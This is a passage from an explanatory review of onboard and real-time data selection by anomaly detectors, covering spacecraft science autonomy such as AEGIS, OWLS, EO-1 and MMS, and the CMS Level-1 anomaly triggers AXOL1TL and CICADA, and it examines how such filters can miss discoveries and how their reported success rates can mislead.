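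Wagstaff and colleagues also described what makes mission teams willing to accept such software. Engineers normally check a spacecraft's actions in advance, which is difficult if those actions depend on what the spacecraft observes. Developers therefore have to simulate many situations and show that the added risk is tolerable. Wagstaff and colleagues recommended simple methods that scientists can understand, and the 200 MHz main processor was too slow for deep neural networks in any case. They also recommended giving the analysis a separate share of that processor so that a fault in it cannot disturb anything else.

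Risk in this sense is mainly risk to the spacecraft and its planned operations. A filter can be safe for the spacecraft and still lose a discovery. One measure of success the researchers proposed for mission engineers is the share of transmitted images that contain something like a plume. It would not reveal such a loss, because it excludes images that are not transmitted.

### Unusual rocks on Mars

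Researchers can also test a filter on anomalies that people have already found in real data. Kerner and colleagues did this with images from Mastcam, a pair of cameras on the Curiosity rover that can photograph the ground in narrow wavelength bands. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (Horton, Kerner and colleagues, 2021) describes the data and the outcome.

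The labeled set contains 64-by-64-pixel image tiles in six bands, taken during the rover's first 1,666 Martian days. Analysts from the camera team marked eight kinds of novelty: meteorites, loose "float" rocks, bedrock, mineral veins, broken rocks, drill holes, piles of dumped sample, and spots the rover had brushed clean. They relied on their own experience and published accounts of important targets, so the set contains only things scientists had already noticed.

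Kerner and colleagues compared RX with three kinds of method that score an image by how badly they rebuild it: principal component analysis, autoencoders, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another tries to detect the fakes. No method was best at everything. Principal component analysis was better at finding unusual composition than unusual shapes. The version of RX that scores each pixel separately did better than other methods on four kinds of anomaly but worse on the other four (float rocks, veins, bedrock and broken rocks), probably because a single pixel carries no information about shape. A broken rock, for example, can have an odd outline but pixels of ordinary colors.

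Three of the four kinds of anomaly on which RX did better are marks that the rover made. Horton and colleagues note that the operations staff will already know about a dump pile, so finding one saves them little time. A filter could therefore have a good average over the eight kinds without being much help.

Horton and colleagues nevertheless chose RX for a tool to help the staff, because its scores are easy to interpret and they mainly wanted to find subtle differences in color. RX once detected a ring around a rock, though the ring was almost invisible in the ordinary color image. Team members suspect the ring is a thin layer of bright dust. The researchers ranked whole sets of images by the highest pixel score because averaging would hide a small feature, but this also lets a single faulty pixel push an image to the top.

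These images had already reached Earth, so the tool allocated the staff's limited time rather than downlink capacity. The staff have about five to ten hours to examine new images before they send the rover its next commands. If they overlook something, they still have the image, but the rover may have to drive back.

### Microbes in a drop of water

The Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS) is a prototype set of six instruments that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built to look for microbes in water from moons such as Europa and Enceladus. According to *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023), such instruments could produce up to 10,000 times more raw data than a mission could send to Earth. One minute of video from one of the OWLS microscopes contains as much data as a proposed Enceladus mission could return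 during its whole surface phase.

The software first summarizes each video. A program called HELM processes video from a holographic microscope, which films particles drifting through a chamber. HELM subtracts the still background and links moving specks from frame to frame into tracks. It then calculates 23 features of each track, such as its speed, its changes of direction and how much it wanders. A classifier trained on labeled tracks uses these features to estimate the probability that the particle is swimming. A second program, FAME, tracks particles that glow under a laser and also measures their brightness and color.

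The summary contains the tracks, small pictures of interesting particles and a "motion history image", in which the color of each pixel shows when that pixel changed most. Drifting particles leave fairly straight lines in this image, while swimmers leave curves or zigzags. With settings that save more space, HELM reduces a 1.26-gigabyte video to about 0.67 megabytes, roughly 1,900 times smaller. If the instruments produced 10,000 times as much data as a mission could send, the mission could still send only about one summary in five, so the software also has to rank them.

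HELM ranks videos partly by a "science utility estimate":

U = (P₁t₁ + P₂t₂ + … + P₅t₅) / 5n

The sum covers the video's five best tracks. P is the probability that the particle is swimming, t is the number of frames in its track, and n is the number of frames in the video. Five particles that certainly swim throughout the video give a utility of 1. A single particle gives at most 0.2 if nothing else appears to swim. The developers accepted this because they assumed that a properly concentrated sample containing life would contain more than one organism.

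In the laboratory, the researchers used water containing known microbes, such as *Bacillus subtilis* and the alga *Chlamydomonas*, as well as unidentified organisms from field samples. In 41 videos from the holographic microscope, human annotators marked 778 tracks, 213 of them from swimmers. HELM's ranking of the videos agreed moderately well with the ranking based on these labels. Kendall's τ was 0.53, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, so the two rankings put roughly three out of four pairs of videos in the same order.

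HELM clearly undervalued one video with ten swimmers. The swimmers were hard to see, sometimes overlapped, and moved in slow curves that were rare in the training data. Life on another moon might well move in ways the training data do not cover. The researchers had also chosen clean videos that met their assumptions, so performance on ordinary data would probably be lower.

A week at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California, was a less controlled test. Using the summaries, the team took about ten minutes to find two organisms that were clearly swimming, the only ones they found in several hours of holographic video. The two were in view for 12 seconds. But the water was far more crowded than HELM was designed for, and particles kept crossing paths, which made its tracking worse. People spotted the swimmers in the motion history images, which do not depend on tracking. This is a good reason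 to send a crude summary alongside a refined one. The team did not have time at the lake to go through all the raw video, so the test does not show how many swimmers were missed.

Crowding can also lower a video's priority. The software multiplies the utility by a data quality score, which falls when there are too many particles to track reliably. A sample full of microbes could therefore be ranked lower, although the software also reports the failed check to people on Earth.

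### Balancing value against variety

Like DEMUD, the OWLS software is designed to avoid sending near-duplicates. It describes each video from the holographic microscope by nine numbers, based on the sizes, speeds and displacements of its particles, and gives lower priority to videos that resemble ones it has already sent. *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft* (Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues, 2025) presents SYNOPSIS, a general version of this ranking that can combine data from several instruments.

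SYNOPSIS selects one observation at a time. It multiplies the utility of each remaining observation by a discount:

d = (1 − α) + α(1 − s) = 1 − αs

Here s is the observation's similarity, from 0 to 1, to the closest match that the software has already sent or selected. Scientists set α. At α = 0 only utility matters, and at α = 1 the discount applies in full.

Suppose observation A has a utility of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, while observation B has a utility of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1. At α = 0, A ranks first with a score of 0.9 to B's 0.4. At α = 0.5, A still ranks first, with 0.54 to B's 0.38. At α = 1, A's score falls to 0.18 and B ranks first with 0.36.

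Because of the multiplication, an observation with a utility of zero stays at zero for every α, however unusual it is. With HELM, being strange would add almost nothing to a motionless cell's score. The OWLS team also demonstrated a ranking by variety alone, which avoids this problem, but scientists would have to choose it before they knew there was anything to find.

Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues replayed real measurements from Curiosity's ChemCam, an instrument that vaporizes spots of rock with a laser and reads their composition from the light. They assumed the rover had lost most of its downlink, and ranked data from 11 sites. They measured utility by the amount of manganese oxide, which can be a sign of past water, and variety by eight other oxides. They compared the results with sending the data in the order the rover collected them.

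SYNOPSIS sent manganese-rich measurements sooner, and its advantage was greatest when only the first 20 to 40 measurements could be sent. At α = 1 the gain in variety was smaller and less consistent, and at α = 0 variety was slightly worse than with the simple queue. The researchers picked these sites because some were already known to contain manganese, and they measured success by the same utility that the software maximizes, so the manganese result is less impressive than it sounds. The replay shows that the ranking does what its designers intended, but it could not show whether scientists would have regretted losing the lowest-ranked measurements.

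### New particles in pairs of jets

Particle physicists have run more demanding planted-signal tests. The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, looked for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet. Ordinary collisions also produce vast numbers of jet pairs, but if the particle exists, the combined masses of its jet pairs should cluster around one value and form a bump on a smoothly falling curve.

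An "inclusive" search looks for this bump without examining the inside of the jets. The anomaly methods first select the pairs with the oddest jets, which is meant to remove much more background than signal. All these collisions had already passed the trigger, so the study tests the selection of recorded data. CMS also runs anomaly detection inside the trigger, with different algorithms.

The physicists used five methods:

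- VAE-QR is an autoencoder that rebuilds the 100 highest-momentum particles in each jet. A second network adjusts the threshold so that the method keeps the oddest 10% of pairs at every mass.
- CWoLa Hunting trains a classifier to distinguish pairs in one range of masses from pairs in the neighboring ranges.
- Tag N' Train does much the same, but first uses an autoencoder's score for one jet to judge whether the other is likely to be anomalous.
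- CATHODE learns what ordinary pairs look like outside the chosen range, generates artificial ones inside it, and trains a classifier to tell these from the real data.
- QUAK also learns from simulated examples of possible new particles, which serve as a loose guide to what an anomaly might look like.

CWoLa Hunting, Tag N' Train and CATHODE all learn a ratio of densities, as Kasieczka and colleagues did. If a share f of the collisions in the chosen range is signal, the ratio is

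p_data(x) / p_background(x) = (1 − f) + f · p_signal(x) / p_background(x)

The left side rises whenever the signal becomes more likely relative to the background. A classifier that learned this ratio perfectly would therefore rank collisions as well as one designed with knowledge of the signal. In practice, the data must contain examples of the signal, or the classifier learns only random fluctuations.

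To test all five methods, the physicists added simulated signals of various strengths to a simulated background and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the training. On the two main test signals, one with two prongs in each jet and one with three, every method was more sensitive than the inclusive search. A version of QUAK trained on the exact signal being sought did better still. The fixed selection for two prongs did worse than no selection on the three-prong signal, and vice versa.

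The results for a wider range of signals are less favorable. The table compares the searches' expected upper limits on the signal, using the best anomaly method in each case. A factor of 2 means the limit is twice as strict as the inclusive search's, and a factor below 1 means it is weaker. The ranges cover different masses of the lighter particles.

| Prongs in the two jets | Improvement, 3 TeV particle | Improvement, 5 TeV particle |
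|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.7–0.8 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.6–4.2 | 0.5–2.4 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.7–2.2 | 1.6–1.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.6–1.8 | 1.2–1.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 3.5 | Not given |
| 6 and 6 | 7.1 | 2.7 |

Even the best anomaly method did worse than the inclusive search on 7 of the 22 signals at 3 TeV and on 11 of the 21 at 5 TeV. Most of these signals had at least one jet that looked ordinary. A very light particle, for example, moves so fast that its two prongs merge and look like one. VAE-QR requires both jets to look odd, and Tag N' Train assumes that both are odd. This assumption helps when both jets are odd, but otherwise it removes much of the signal.

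CMS had already run a dedicated search for one signal, which has two prongs in one jet and four in the other. That search set significantly stricter limits than the anomaly methods did. The anomaly methods therefore cover more possibilities than a dedicated search but are less sensitive to each.

A search can also tolerate losses that triage cannot. Physicists judge a filter by the share of signal it keeps divided by the square root of the share of background it keeps. A filter that keeps 40% of the signal and 1% of the background scores 0.4/√0.01 = 4, so the signal stands out four times as clearly even though the filter discards 60% of it. That is an excellent result for a particle that appears in many collisions, but the same filter would have a 60% chance of losing something a spacecraft saw only once.

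The physicists then applied the methods to collision data from 2016 to 2018. The data amounted to 138 inverse femtobarns, which means that a process with a rate, or "cross section", of one femtobarn would occur about 138 times. No method found an excess above three standard deviations. The largest was 2.9, at a mass of 2.3 TeV, from a version of CATHODE that also looks for signs of bottom quarks. Excesses of this size can easily arise by chance when physicists examine many masses with several methods.

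An empty result cannot show whether the methods would have found a real particle, so CMS also tested the approach on one that physicists already know. Vami reports that a classifier trained without labels picked out top quarks in real data, with a significance above ten standard deviations by a simple estimate. The physicists then checked which inputs most affected the classifier's output, and from these they could work out that the selected jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three prongs, which together identify the top quark. This is strong evidence that the approach works outside simulations. But the inputs included measures of bottom quarks and three-prong jets, which physicists already use to recognize top quarks, so an unknown particle could be harder to find.

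### Hiding the anomaly from the developers

The people who build a filter usually also choose the anomalies that test it, which can make the results look too good even if the filter never trains on those anomalies. In the CMS study, only QUAK trained on the simulated signals. But the CMS Collaboration (2025) explains in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* that the signals also influenced the other methods. For CWoLa Hunting, the physicists combined the two jets' scores in the way that worked most reliably across the test signals. For CATHODE, they chose the measure of prongs that was sensitive to a broader set of signals.

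The CMS search includes one measurement of how much sensitivity is lost when a signal isn't anticipated. When the physicists removed a signal from QUAK's training examples, QUAK's sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30%. Some of the remaining examples had similar jets, so the loss could be larger for a signal unlike any of them.

A stricter test would have one team choose the anomalies and another build the filter without being told what kinds to expect. Some of the data should contain no anomalies, so that the builders cannot assume there is something to find. The teams would count the misses for each kind of anomaly at the downlink or trigger rate the filter will have in operation, and compare them with the misses from a random sample of the same size. The test would still cover only anomalies the first team could imagine, but the builders could no longer tune the filter to them in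 advance.

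## What onboard selection has done in flight

In flight, selection software processes whatever the instruments record, which can include anomalies that nobody thought to plant in test data. But operators can count its mistakes only if they also receive the data it would have dropped, which is rarely possible.

### Cloud filtering on Earth Observing-1

Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues ran three algorithms onboard the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) from November 2016 to March 2017: two cloud detectors and a salience score, which compares each pixel's brightness with that of its surroundings. The engineers had the images, so they could check the software's labels against them. A satellite that detects clouds can leave out areas where they hide the ground and use the downlink for other data.

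EO-1's processor ran at 12 MHz, and each algorithm could use only three of the spectrometer's 220 wavelength bands. The main cloud detector was a decision forest, a set of decision trees that each classify a pixel through a series of tests on it and its neighbors. The researchers trained it on four images in which people had marked pixels as clear or cloudy. The best version that fit in the available memory had two trees of nine nodes each.

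On images held out from training, an average of 94.9% of the pixels that the forest labeled cloudy were cloudy (its precision), and it found 77.2% of all cloudy pixels (its recall). The designers cared more about precision because a missed cloud wastes some downlink, while a later program might delete clear ground that was labeled cloudy. They considered it "better to mistakenly preserve a cloud than to mistakenly omit good data". Recall would matter more for a detector that looks for interesting things, because low recall would lose discoveries.

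Precision also depends on how cloudy the scenes are. Suppose half of a 100,000-pixel scene is cloudy and the forest performs as it did on the ground. It correctly marks about 38,600 cloudy pixels for deletion and wrongly marks about 2,100 clear ones, which is 4% of the clear pixels. If only a tenth of the next scene is cloudy and the forest mislabels clear pixels at the same rate, it marks about 7,700 cloudy pixels and 3,700 clear ones. A third of the pixels marked for deletion would then be good data, although the detector hasn't changed.

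In orbit, the forest ran 22 times, and gaps or corruption in the data spoiled three of the results. In the remaining 19 images, it found clouds in six of the eight cloudy scenes. The two it missed had very thin clouds or poor light. In two other scenes, it mistook bright surface deposits or snow for cloud. If both were among the 11 cloud-free scenes, the error rate was 18%, but with so few scenes the true rate could be from about 2% to 52%. The researchers counted these errors by scene, so the count doesn't show how much clear ground a deletion rule would have removed.

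The kind of error a filter makes matters as much as its error rate. Dropping 4% of clear pixels at random does little harm, because neighboring pixels show much the same ground. But a filter that misclassifies bright deposits as cloud could drop the same deposit on every pass, and a bright patch on dark ground may be what a geologist most wants to see.

The other cloud detector used brightness thresholds in three bands, two of them in the infrared. It had lower precision and recall in ground tests (90.6% and 65.8%), and the team raised its thresholds slightly before flight to make it more cautious. In seven runs, it found clouds in two of three cloudy scenes and raised no false alarms in the four clear ones. Its infrared bands may have helped it avoid mistaking snow for clouds, since snow is much darker than most clouds at the longest wavelength it used, but four clear scenes are too few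 to tell.

The salience score also produced 19 results. The regions it highlighted included mountains, channels, streambeds, buildings and the edges of clouds. These stand out from their surroundings, so the score worked as designed, but nobody measured whether scientists would have chosen the same regions or which of their choices the score missed. An earlier test on the small satellite IPEX, in which the algorithm picked out small lakes in Tibet without any training, also lacked this comparison.

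The highlighted cloud edges also show why a mission would probably need to remove clouds before looking for novel features. But if the cloud detector discarded a bright deposit, it would never be scored for novelty.

### Dust devils on Mars

Software on NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, went further and decided which images to send. The rover team had first used a more cautious method. According to The Planetary Society's *Gusev dust devil, sol 459*, Spirit took a series of 21 images and sent a few in full, along with thumbnails of all 21. People then looked for dust devils, the small whirlwinds that lift Martian dust, and decided which other full images to request.

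A later program called Watch collected images for hours and sent only those in which it detected active dust devils, so the rover could watch for much longer with the same downlink. But with thumbnails, a person could still notice a dust devil, or something else, in a frame that nobody had requested. If Watch rejected a frame and sent no thumbnail, nobody on Earth could check that frame.

A very small summary would not necessarily solve this. *Onboard Science* (2007), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how the rovers' cloud detector reduced a 2 Mb image to a 512-byte thumbnail. At that size, summaries of 21 images would total less than 11 kilobytes. However, the thumbnail was a two-tone map of what the software had found, not a small photograph, so any cloud it had missed would not appear.

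### Choosing rocks on Mars

AEGIS, the best-documented selection system on Mars, adds observations instead of removing them. When a rover finishes a drive, several hours of daylight may pass before scientists on Earth see pictures of the new location and can send commands. Without AEGIS, the rover would either make no targeted measurements in that time or fire its laser in a direction chosen before anyone had seen the location.

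AEGIS begins with a stereo picture from the navigation cameras. It detects edges, joins them into closed outlines, and treats each outline as a possible rock. It then measures properties such as size, brightness, shape and distance, removes targets that are unsafe or out of range, and ranks the rest by preferences that scientists set. Finally, it points a laser instrument that measures composition, such as Curiosity's ChemCam, at the highest-ranked target or targets.

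The Curiosity rover has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016 and Perseverance since 2022. By May 11, 2026, according to NASA JPL, it had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. For Curiosity, the laboratory also compares its choices with the results expected from blind pointing:

| Period on Curiosity | Measure | AEGIS | Blind pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Hit the preferred material | Over 93% | About 24% |
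| First four years | Hit the preferred material | Over 86% | Under 20% |
| First four years | Hit outcrop or other rock | Over 90% | Under 40% |

Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) report the first-year figure in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*. They measured it over the last 2.5 kilometers of driving into unexplored terrain. Curiosity's average number of laser shots per Martian day also rose about 22%, from 255 to 311, after AEGIS came into use.

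These are good results, and blind pointing is a fair comparison because it was the realistic alternative. But the scientists chose the preferred material beforehand, so the percentages measure how well AEGIS finds what they asked for, not how often it passed over a rock that a geologist at the site would have found surprising.

AEGIS has nevertheless contributed to some surprises. One of its targets on Curiosity had the highest chlorine concentration that the rover's laser instrument had ever measured. Another was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. Both led to follow-up campaigns. On Perseverance, an AEGIS target gave the first detection in Jezero crater of silica-enriched material from an ancient hydrothermal system. The software chose these rocks by their appearance, with no information about their chemistry. It provided more measurements, in places where the rover might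 otherwise have made none. Nobody has shown whether the same number of laser shots at randomly chosen rocks would have found as much.

*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the software's failures on Perseverance. The default settings favor light-colored outcrop, because bedrock there is usually lighter than the surrounding soil. Where rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, AEGIS sometimes picks a patch of light soil between them. The researchers say this happens in a small minority of cases but give no percentage. In a few cases AEGIS found no acceptable target, once because the rover had stopped on a slope with the Sun in the camera's view.

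A poor choice usually wastes one measurement. The picture of the scene remains, and scientists can choose another rock if the rover is still there. On Curiosity, scientists still chose most of the laser targets themselves, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*.

That safeguard is weaker when the rover has to cover ground quickly. During a 2.44-kilometer drive that took Perseverance 83 Martian days, the scientists and AEGIS each chose 56 of the 112 laser targets, and AEGIS chose every target in 12 of the 48 plans sent to the rover. AEGIS results can also influence whether the rover stays at a site. In one case, they showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team moved on without taking a sample. That saved time, but if the software had selected unrepresentative rocks, the team could have left too early. Extra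 measurements can therefore indirectly lead a team to miss observations if people treat a biased selection as representative.

### A scientist chooses, and software learns from the choices

On the Magnetospheric Multiscale mission (MMS), a scientist on duty chooses which intervals of data the satellites send at full resolution. Its main targets are the regions where magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which can be as little as two miles across and last tenths of a second. NASA's *Finding Magnetic Eruptions in Space, With an AI Assistant* reports that MMS had measured just over 50 of these regions in its first five years.

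The scientist therefore looks for crossings of the magnetopause, where such regions often form. One orbit may contain two to 100 crossings, along with other events that look similar. Seventy-three volunteers shared the work in weeklong shifts. A shift was nearly a full-time job at first, though an experienced scientist later needed only a few hours a week. Rick Wilder, who trained many of the volunteers, said that "fatigue is always in the back of our mind".

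Since October 2019, the neural network that Argall and colleagues trained has marked likely crossings for the scientist to check. It uses the measurements before and after each moment because people also judge a crossing by how the data change over time. NASA reported that the network matched human judgments about 70% of the time, which is consistent with the earlier five-month comparison. Barbara Giles, the mission's senior project scientist, expected such methods to make the scientist on duty redundant within a few years.

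*Advanced methods for analyzing in-situ observations of magnetic reconnection* (2023) describes human selection as still the primary method, although the mission had run automatic selection on the satellites and on the ground. Scientists chose most of the intervals that the onboard software chose and added others.

A network trained on these choices can correct some human errors but will probably repeat others. Suppose tired scientists overlook 10% of ordinary crossings at random. The other 90% are still labeled "selected", so a well-trained network learns to give all such crossings a high score, including those a tired person would skip. Now suppose no scientist has ever selected another kind of event, because nobody recognizes it in the low-resolution data. None of its examples are labeled "selected", so the network learns to give it a low score.

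Training on scientists' choices can thus make up for their lapses in attention, but not for a blind spot they all share. On MMS, such a blind spot also persists because the satellites overwrite the full-rate data that could reveal it.

Ghuge, Gershman and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Haystack*, make a similar point about labels. They study current sheets, thin layers where the magnetic field changes sharply and reconnection can occur. Researchers disagree about which sheets count as reconnecting, and a model trained on labeled events learns whichever convention the labelers used. An earlier version of their work failed because they had inserted real events into an artificial background, and the classifier learned to recognize the join between the two.

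Their new method needs no labeled collection. They took one well-studied event from January 2017 and generated 3,000 artificial variations of it, with different strengths, thicknesses and background noise. A network then scored short windows of real data by how closely they resembled these variations. From 22,775 windows covering 1.58 hours, the method selected 270 candidates. The researchers reviewed them and judged 93 to be possible reconnection events and another 118 to resemble current sheets, so 78% were worth further study. Only 22 of the detections matched events in a published catalog.

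This suggests that the catalog was far from complete. But the 78% applies only to the windows that the method selected, and does not measure how many events were in the other 22,505. Using a single event as the template also creates a blind spot. For instance, the researchers excluded artificial examples with more than three sharp changes in the field, so the method may give a low score to a more complicated event. These data had already reached Earth, so anyone can return to the rejected windows, which would not be possible if the same method had chosen what to send.

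Other methods use no examples of the target. *Generalized Time-Series Analysis for In-Situ Spacecraft Observations* proposes a novelty score that combines principal components with a model of the boundary around ordinary data, and demonstrates it on data from MMS and another mission. The method is meant partly for small satellites, whose operators can't afford a scientist on duty. The score doesn't depend on anyone's past selections, but it has the usual limits of novelty scores.

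### Pointing away from clouds

On recent flights, satellites have made the selection before taking the detailed image. In 2025, NASA tested this approach, called "dynamic targeting", on the briefcase-size satellite CogniSAT-6. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* says the aim is to avoid storing, processing and sending images that researchers can't use.

The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground it will pass over 60 to 90 seconds later. A neural network marks the clouds in this image. The software then averages the cloud cover along the direction of travel, finds the clearest strip, and tilts the satellite back to photograph it in detail. By late August 2025, the team had flown eight tests.

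In flight, the color bands did not line up properly at such a steep angle, which was a problem for the first classifiers because they relied on several bands. The team switched to a single-band classifier, which performed adequately. A cloud detector can thus fail because images taken in orbit differ from those its designers expected, even if the clouds look as expected.

This use of dynamic targeting deletes no data, but the satellite never takes a detailed image of the ground it rejects. If the software mistakes snow for cloud, as EO-1's did, the satellite points its camera elsewhere. The forward-looking image could still reveal the mistake if the operators keep it. The same method can point the camera toward clouds, storms or fires, which would change what the mission tends to miss. The Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 already uses cloud avoidance in normal operation.

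### Success rates that leave out the rejected data

Ben Smith of NASA's Earth Science Technology Office said dynamic targeting would give scientists "a much higher proportion of usable data". This is a benefit, but a filter can also raise the proportion by discarding more good images. Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 pictures, 500 of them clear. A lenient filter keeps 600, including 490 clear ones, so 82% of what it sends is usable and it loses 10 clear pictures. A strict filter keeps 300, all clear, which raises the usable share to 100% but loses 200 clear pictures.

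If the downlink has room for only 300 pictures, the satellite has to lose at least 200 clear ones anyway. It then matters which 300 it sends, but the proportion of usable data would be the same whether it lost 200 more views of the same farmland or every view of a snowfield.

No operator of the systems described here appears to have published how many good observations its filter wrongly discarded in routine use. The closest figure is EO-1's two false cloud detections, which come from a short trial. The European Space Agency did set a target for this kind of software. In *NOvelty or Anomaly Hunter (NOAH)*, a project to select data onboard, the agency warned that existing ways to limit data, such as choosing observation times arbitrarily or deleting old files from the queue, could cause a spacecraft to miss important phenomena.

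NOAH aimed for 90% true positives. If that is the share of interesting images the software finds, meeting the target would still mean missing one in ten. The project built on an earlier system that scientists had trained to find algal blooms and rock outcrops, so reaching 90% on similar tests would be weak evidence that the software could find a phenomenon nobody had described. ESA lists NOAH as closed at technology readiness level 4, which means it was tested in a laboratory but not in flight.

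A long operating record without a known loss is weak evidence that a filter is safe, because the images Watch sent to Earth would look the same whether it had missed one dust devil or a hundred. The record is more informative when the spacecraft also sends a reduced version of what it rejected, such as Spirit's thumbnails or the low-resolution data from MMS. Even then, people can find only the misses that are visible in the reduced version.

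Europa Clipper has no flight record of onboard selection yet, and there is no public sign that the mission has adopted the proposed software for ranking files by their content. The mission could still add it before the spacecraft reaches Jupiter, since EO-1 received its cloud detectors 16 years after launch and Curiosity received AEGIS three years after landing. The developers suggest leaving the software off during the first flyby. If the mission adopts the software, this would be especially useful, because the team could run it on Earth on the data from that flyby and see which files it would have sent last.

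## Anomaly triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider cannot recover collisions that the Level-1 trigger rejects, and they worry that a trigger built from expected signatures could be rejecting new physics. Quinnan (2025), who works on one of the CMS detector's anomaly triggers, asked in a talk whether physicists are missing something "because we did not design a suitable trigger".

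*Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes CMS's "menu" of 141 purpose-built Level-1 algorithms. Each selects collisions with a feature physicists expect to want, such as an energetic electron, a pair of muons with a certain combined mass, or a large H_T, the sum of the jets' momenta at right angles to the beam. A collision passes if at least one algorithm accepts it.

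*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* explains how such a menu can leave gaps. An algorithm designed for one physical process finds it efficiently but is of little use for others. One that accepts any sufficiently energetic jet or electron covers many more processes but needs a high threshold to keep its rate down, so it misses new physics involving low-energy particles.

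In 2024, CMS collected data with two additional algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA. Both learn what ordinary collisions look like and accept those that differ. One acceptance is enough to keep a collision, so they cannot reject anything that another algorithm would keep. AEGIS on Mars similarly adds measurements instead of removing them. The two algorithms could still do harm indirectly, because the Level-1 trigger can pass only about 100,000 collisions a second and every algorithm uses some of that capacity. They could also miss the same surprises as the other algorithms.

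### How AXOL1TL scores a collision

AXOL1TL takes its input from what the trigger hardware has already reconstructed: ten jets, four electrons or photons, four muons, and the missing transverse energy, an imbalance that can mean a particle escaped detection (Gandrakota, 2024, *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*). For each jet or particle, the network receives two angles and the momentum perpendicular to the beam.

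The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder describes each collision by eight bell curves, each with a mean μ and a width σ, and its decoder rebuilds the collision from values drawn from those curves. Training penalizes the rebuilding error, as in an ordinary autoencoder, and adds a penalty for every curve that differs from a standard one with a mean of 0 and a width of 1:

D = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

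This penalty is zero for a standard curve and grows as the mean moves away from 0. Training therefore moves a mean far from 0 only if this makes the collisions much easier to rebuild.

The physicists developed the 2024 version with zero-bias data that CMS had recorded in 2023, using half for training and half for validation and tests. The collider was then producing about 62 proton collisions each time two bunches crossed, an overlap that physicists call pileup.

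During data-taking, the 2024 version ran only the encoder, which saved time and space on the chip. Its score is the sum of the squared means:

A = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

If all eight means are 0.5, the score is 2, and changing one of them to 4 raises it to 17.75. The trigger accepts a collision if its score is above a threshold, which the physicists set so that collisions are accepted at a rate they can handle. CMS tested five thresholds, from very loose to very tight.

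Without the decoder, the trigger cannot use the full rebuilding error, which can expose a collision that the encoder describes badly. It uses the sum of squared means instead, so an unfamiliar collision that the encoder happens to place near zero looks ordinary, however badly the decoder would have rebuilt it. A nearly empty collision also gives the network little to describe, so the means can stay close to zero. This may be one reason why crowded collisions tend to score higher.

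Gandrakota nevertheless expected a considerable benefit for Higgs bosons that decay in an exotic way into four bottom quarks. At a rate of 1,000 collisions a second, the estimated gain in efficiency over the rest of the Level-1 trigger was 46%.

### The 2025 version

In 2025, CMS changed both AXOL1TL's features and its score. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) describes this fifth version, which adds a feature extractor trained with VICReg, a method that needs no labels. VICReg trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same input. It also requires each feature to vary between inputs and penalizes features that duplicate one another.

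The new score is the squared reconstruction error, Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. A collision that the encoder describes badly can now receive a high score, whereas a score based on the encoder alone could miss it. Like other autoencoders, the network may still reconstruct an unfamiliar collision well and so give it a low score.

The fifth version kept more of most simulated signals than the fourth at the same total rate. It also kept more than a trigger based on H_T did, while running at a lower rate. CMS gave the new version a larger share of the trigger's capacity, according to Giorgetti (2025), and a sixth version is in development.

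The improvement covers only "most" of the signals. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about the choice of variables suggests that such uneven improvement will often happen, because new features change which collisions look rare. VICReg also trains the network to ignore the differences that designers introduced between the altered copies, so the features would tend to hide a surprising collision that differed from ordinary ones only in those ways. The 2024 and 2025 data also rest on different definitions of an anomaly, so one version might have discarded a collision that the other would have kept.

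### How CICADA uses energy before reconstruction

CICADA works at an earlier stage, before the trigger has identified any jets or electrons. Its input comes from 4,032 calorimeter "towers", small sections of the detector that each measure energy. The trigger sums these energies in blocks of four by four towers (Kennedy, 2025, *CICADA*), producing 252 regions that form an image 18 pixels wide and 14 high.

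A large "teacher" network, an autoencoder with about 300,000 parameters, learns to rebuild these images from zero-bias data. Its score is the average squared error over the 252 regions. In one example, an ordinary collision scored 2.57, while a simulated collision that produced supersymmetric particles scored 14.89.

The teacher is too large and slow for the Level-1 trigger, so the CICADA team trained a much smaller "student" network to predict the teacher's score directly from the image, without reconstructing it. Kennedy puts the student's size at about 4,000 parameters, while *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms* puts it at about 10,000. The score is on a logarithmic scale, which makes the rare large values easier for the student to learn.

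Early access to the data matters because reconstruction already selects what to keep. The trigger identifies concentrations of energy that resemble jets, electrons or other known objects, and AXOL1TL receives only a limited number of them. Some theories predict collisions that produce many low-energy particles spread in all directions. If the particles' energy forms few recognizable jets, AXOL1TL receives a short, unremarkable list, even though the calorimeter image may look very unusual.

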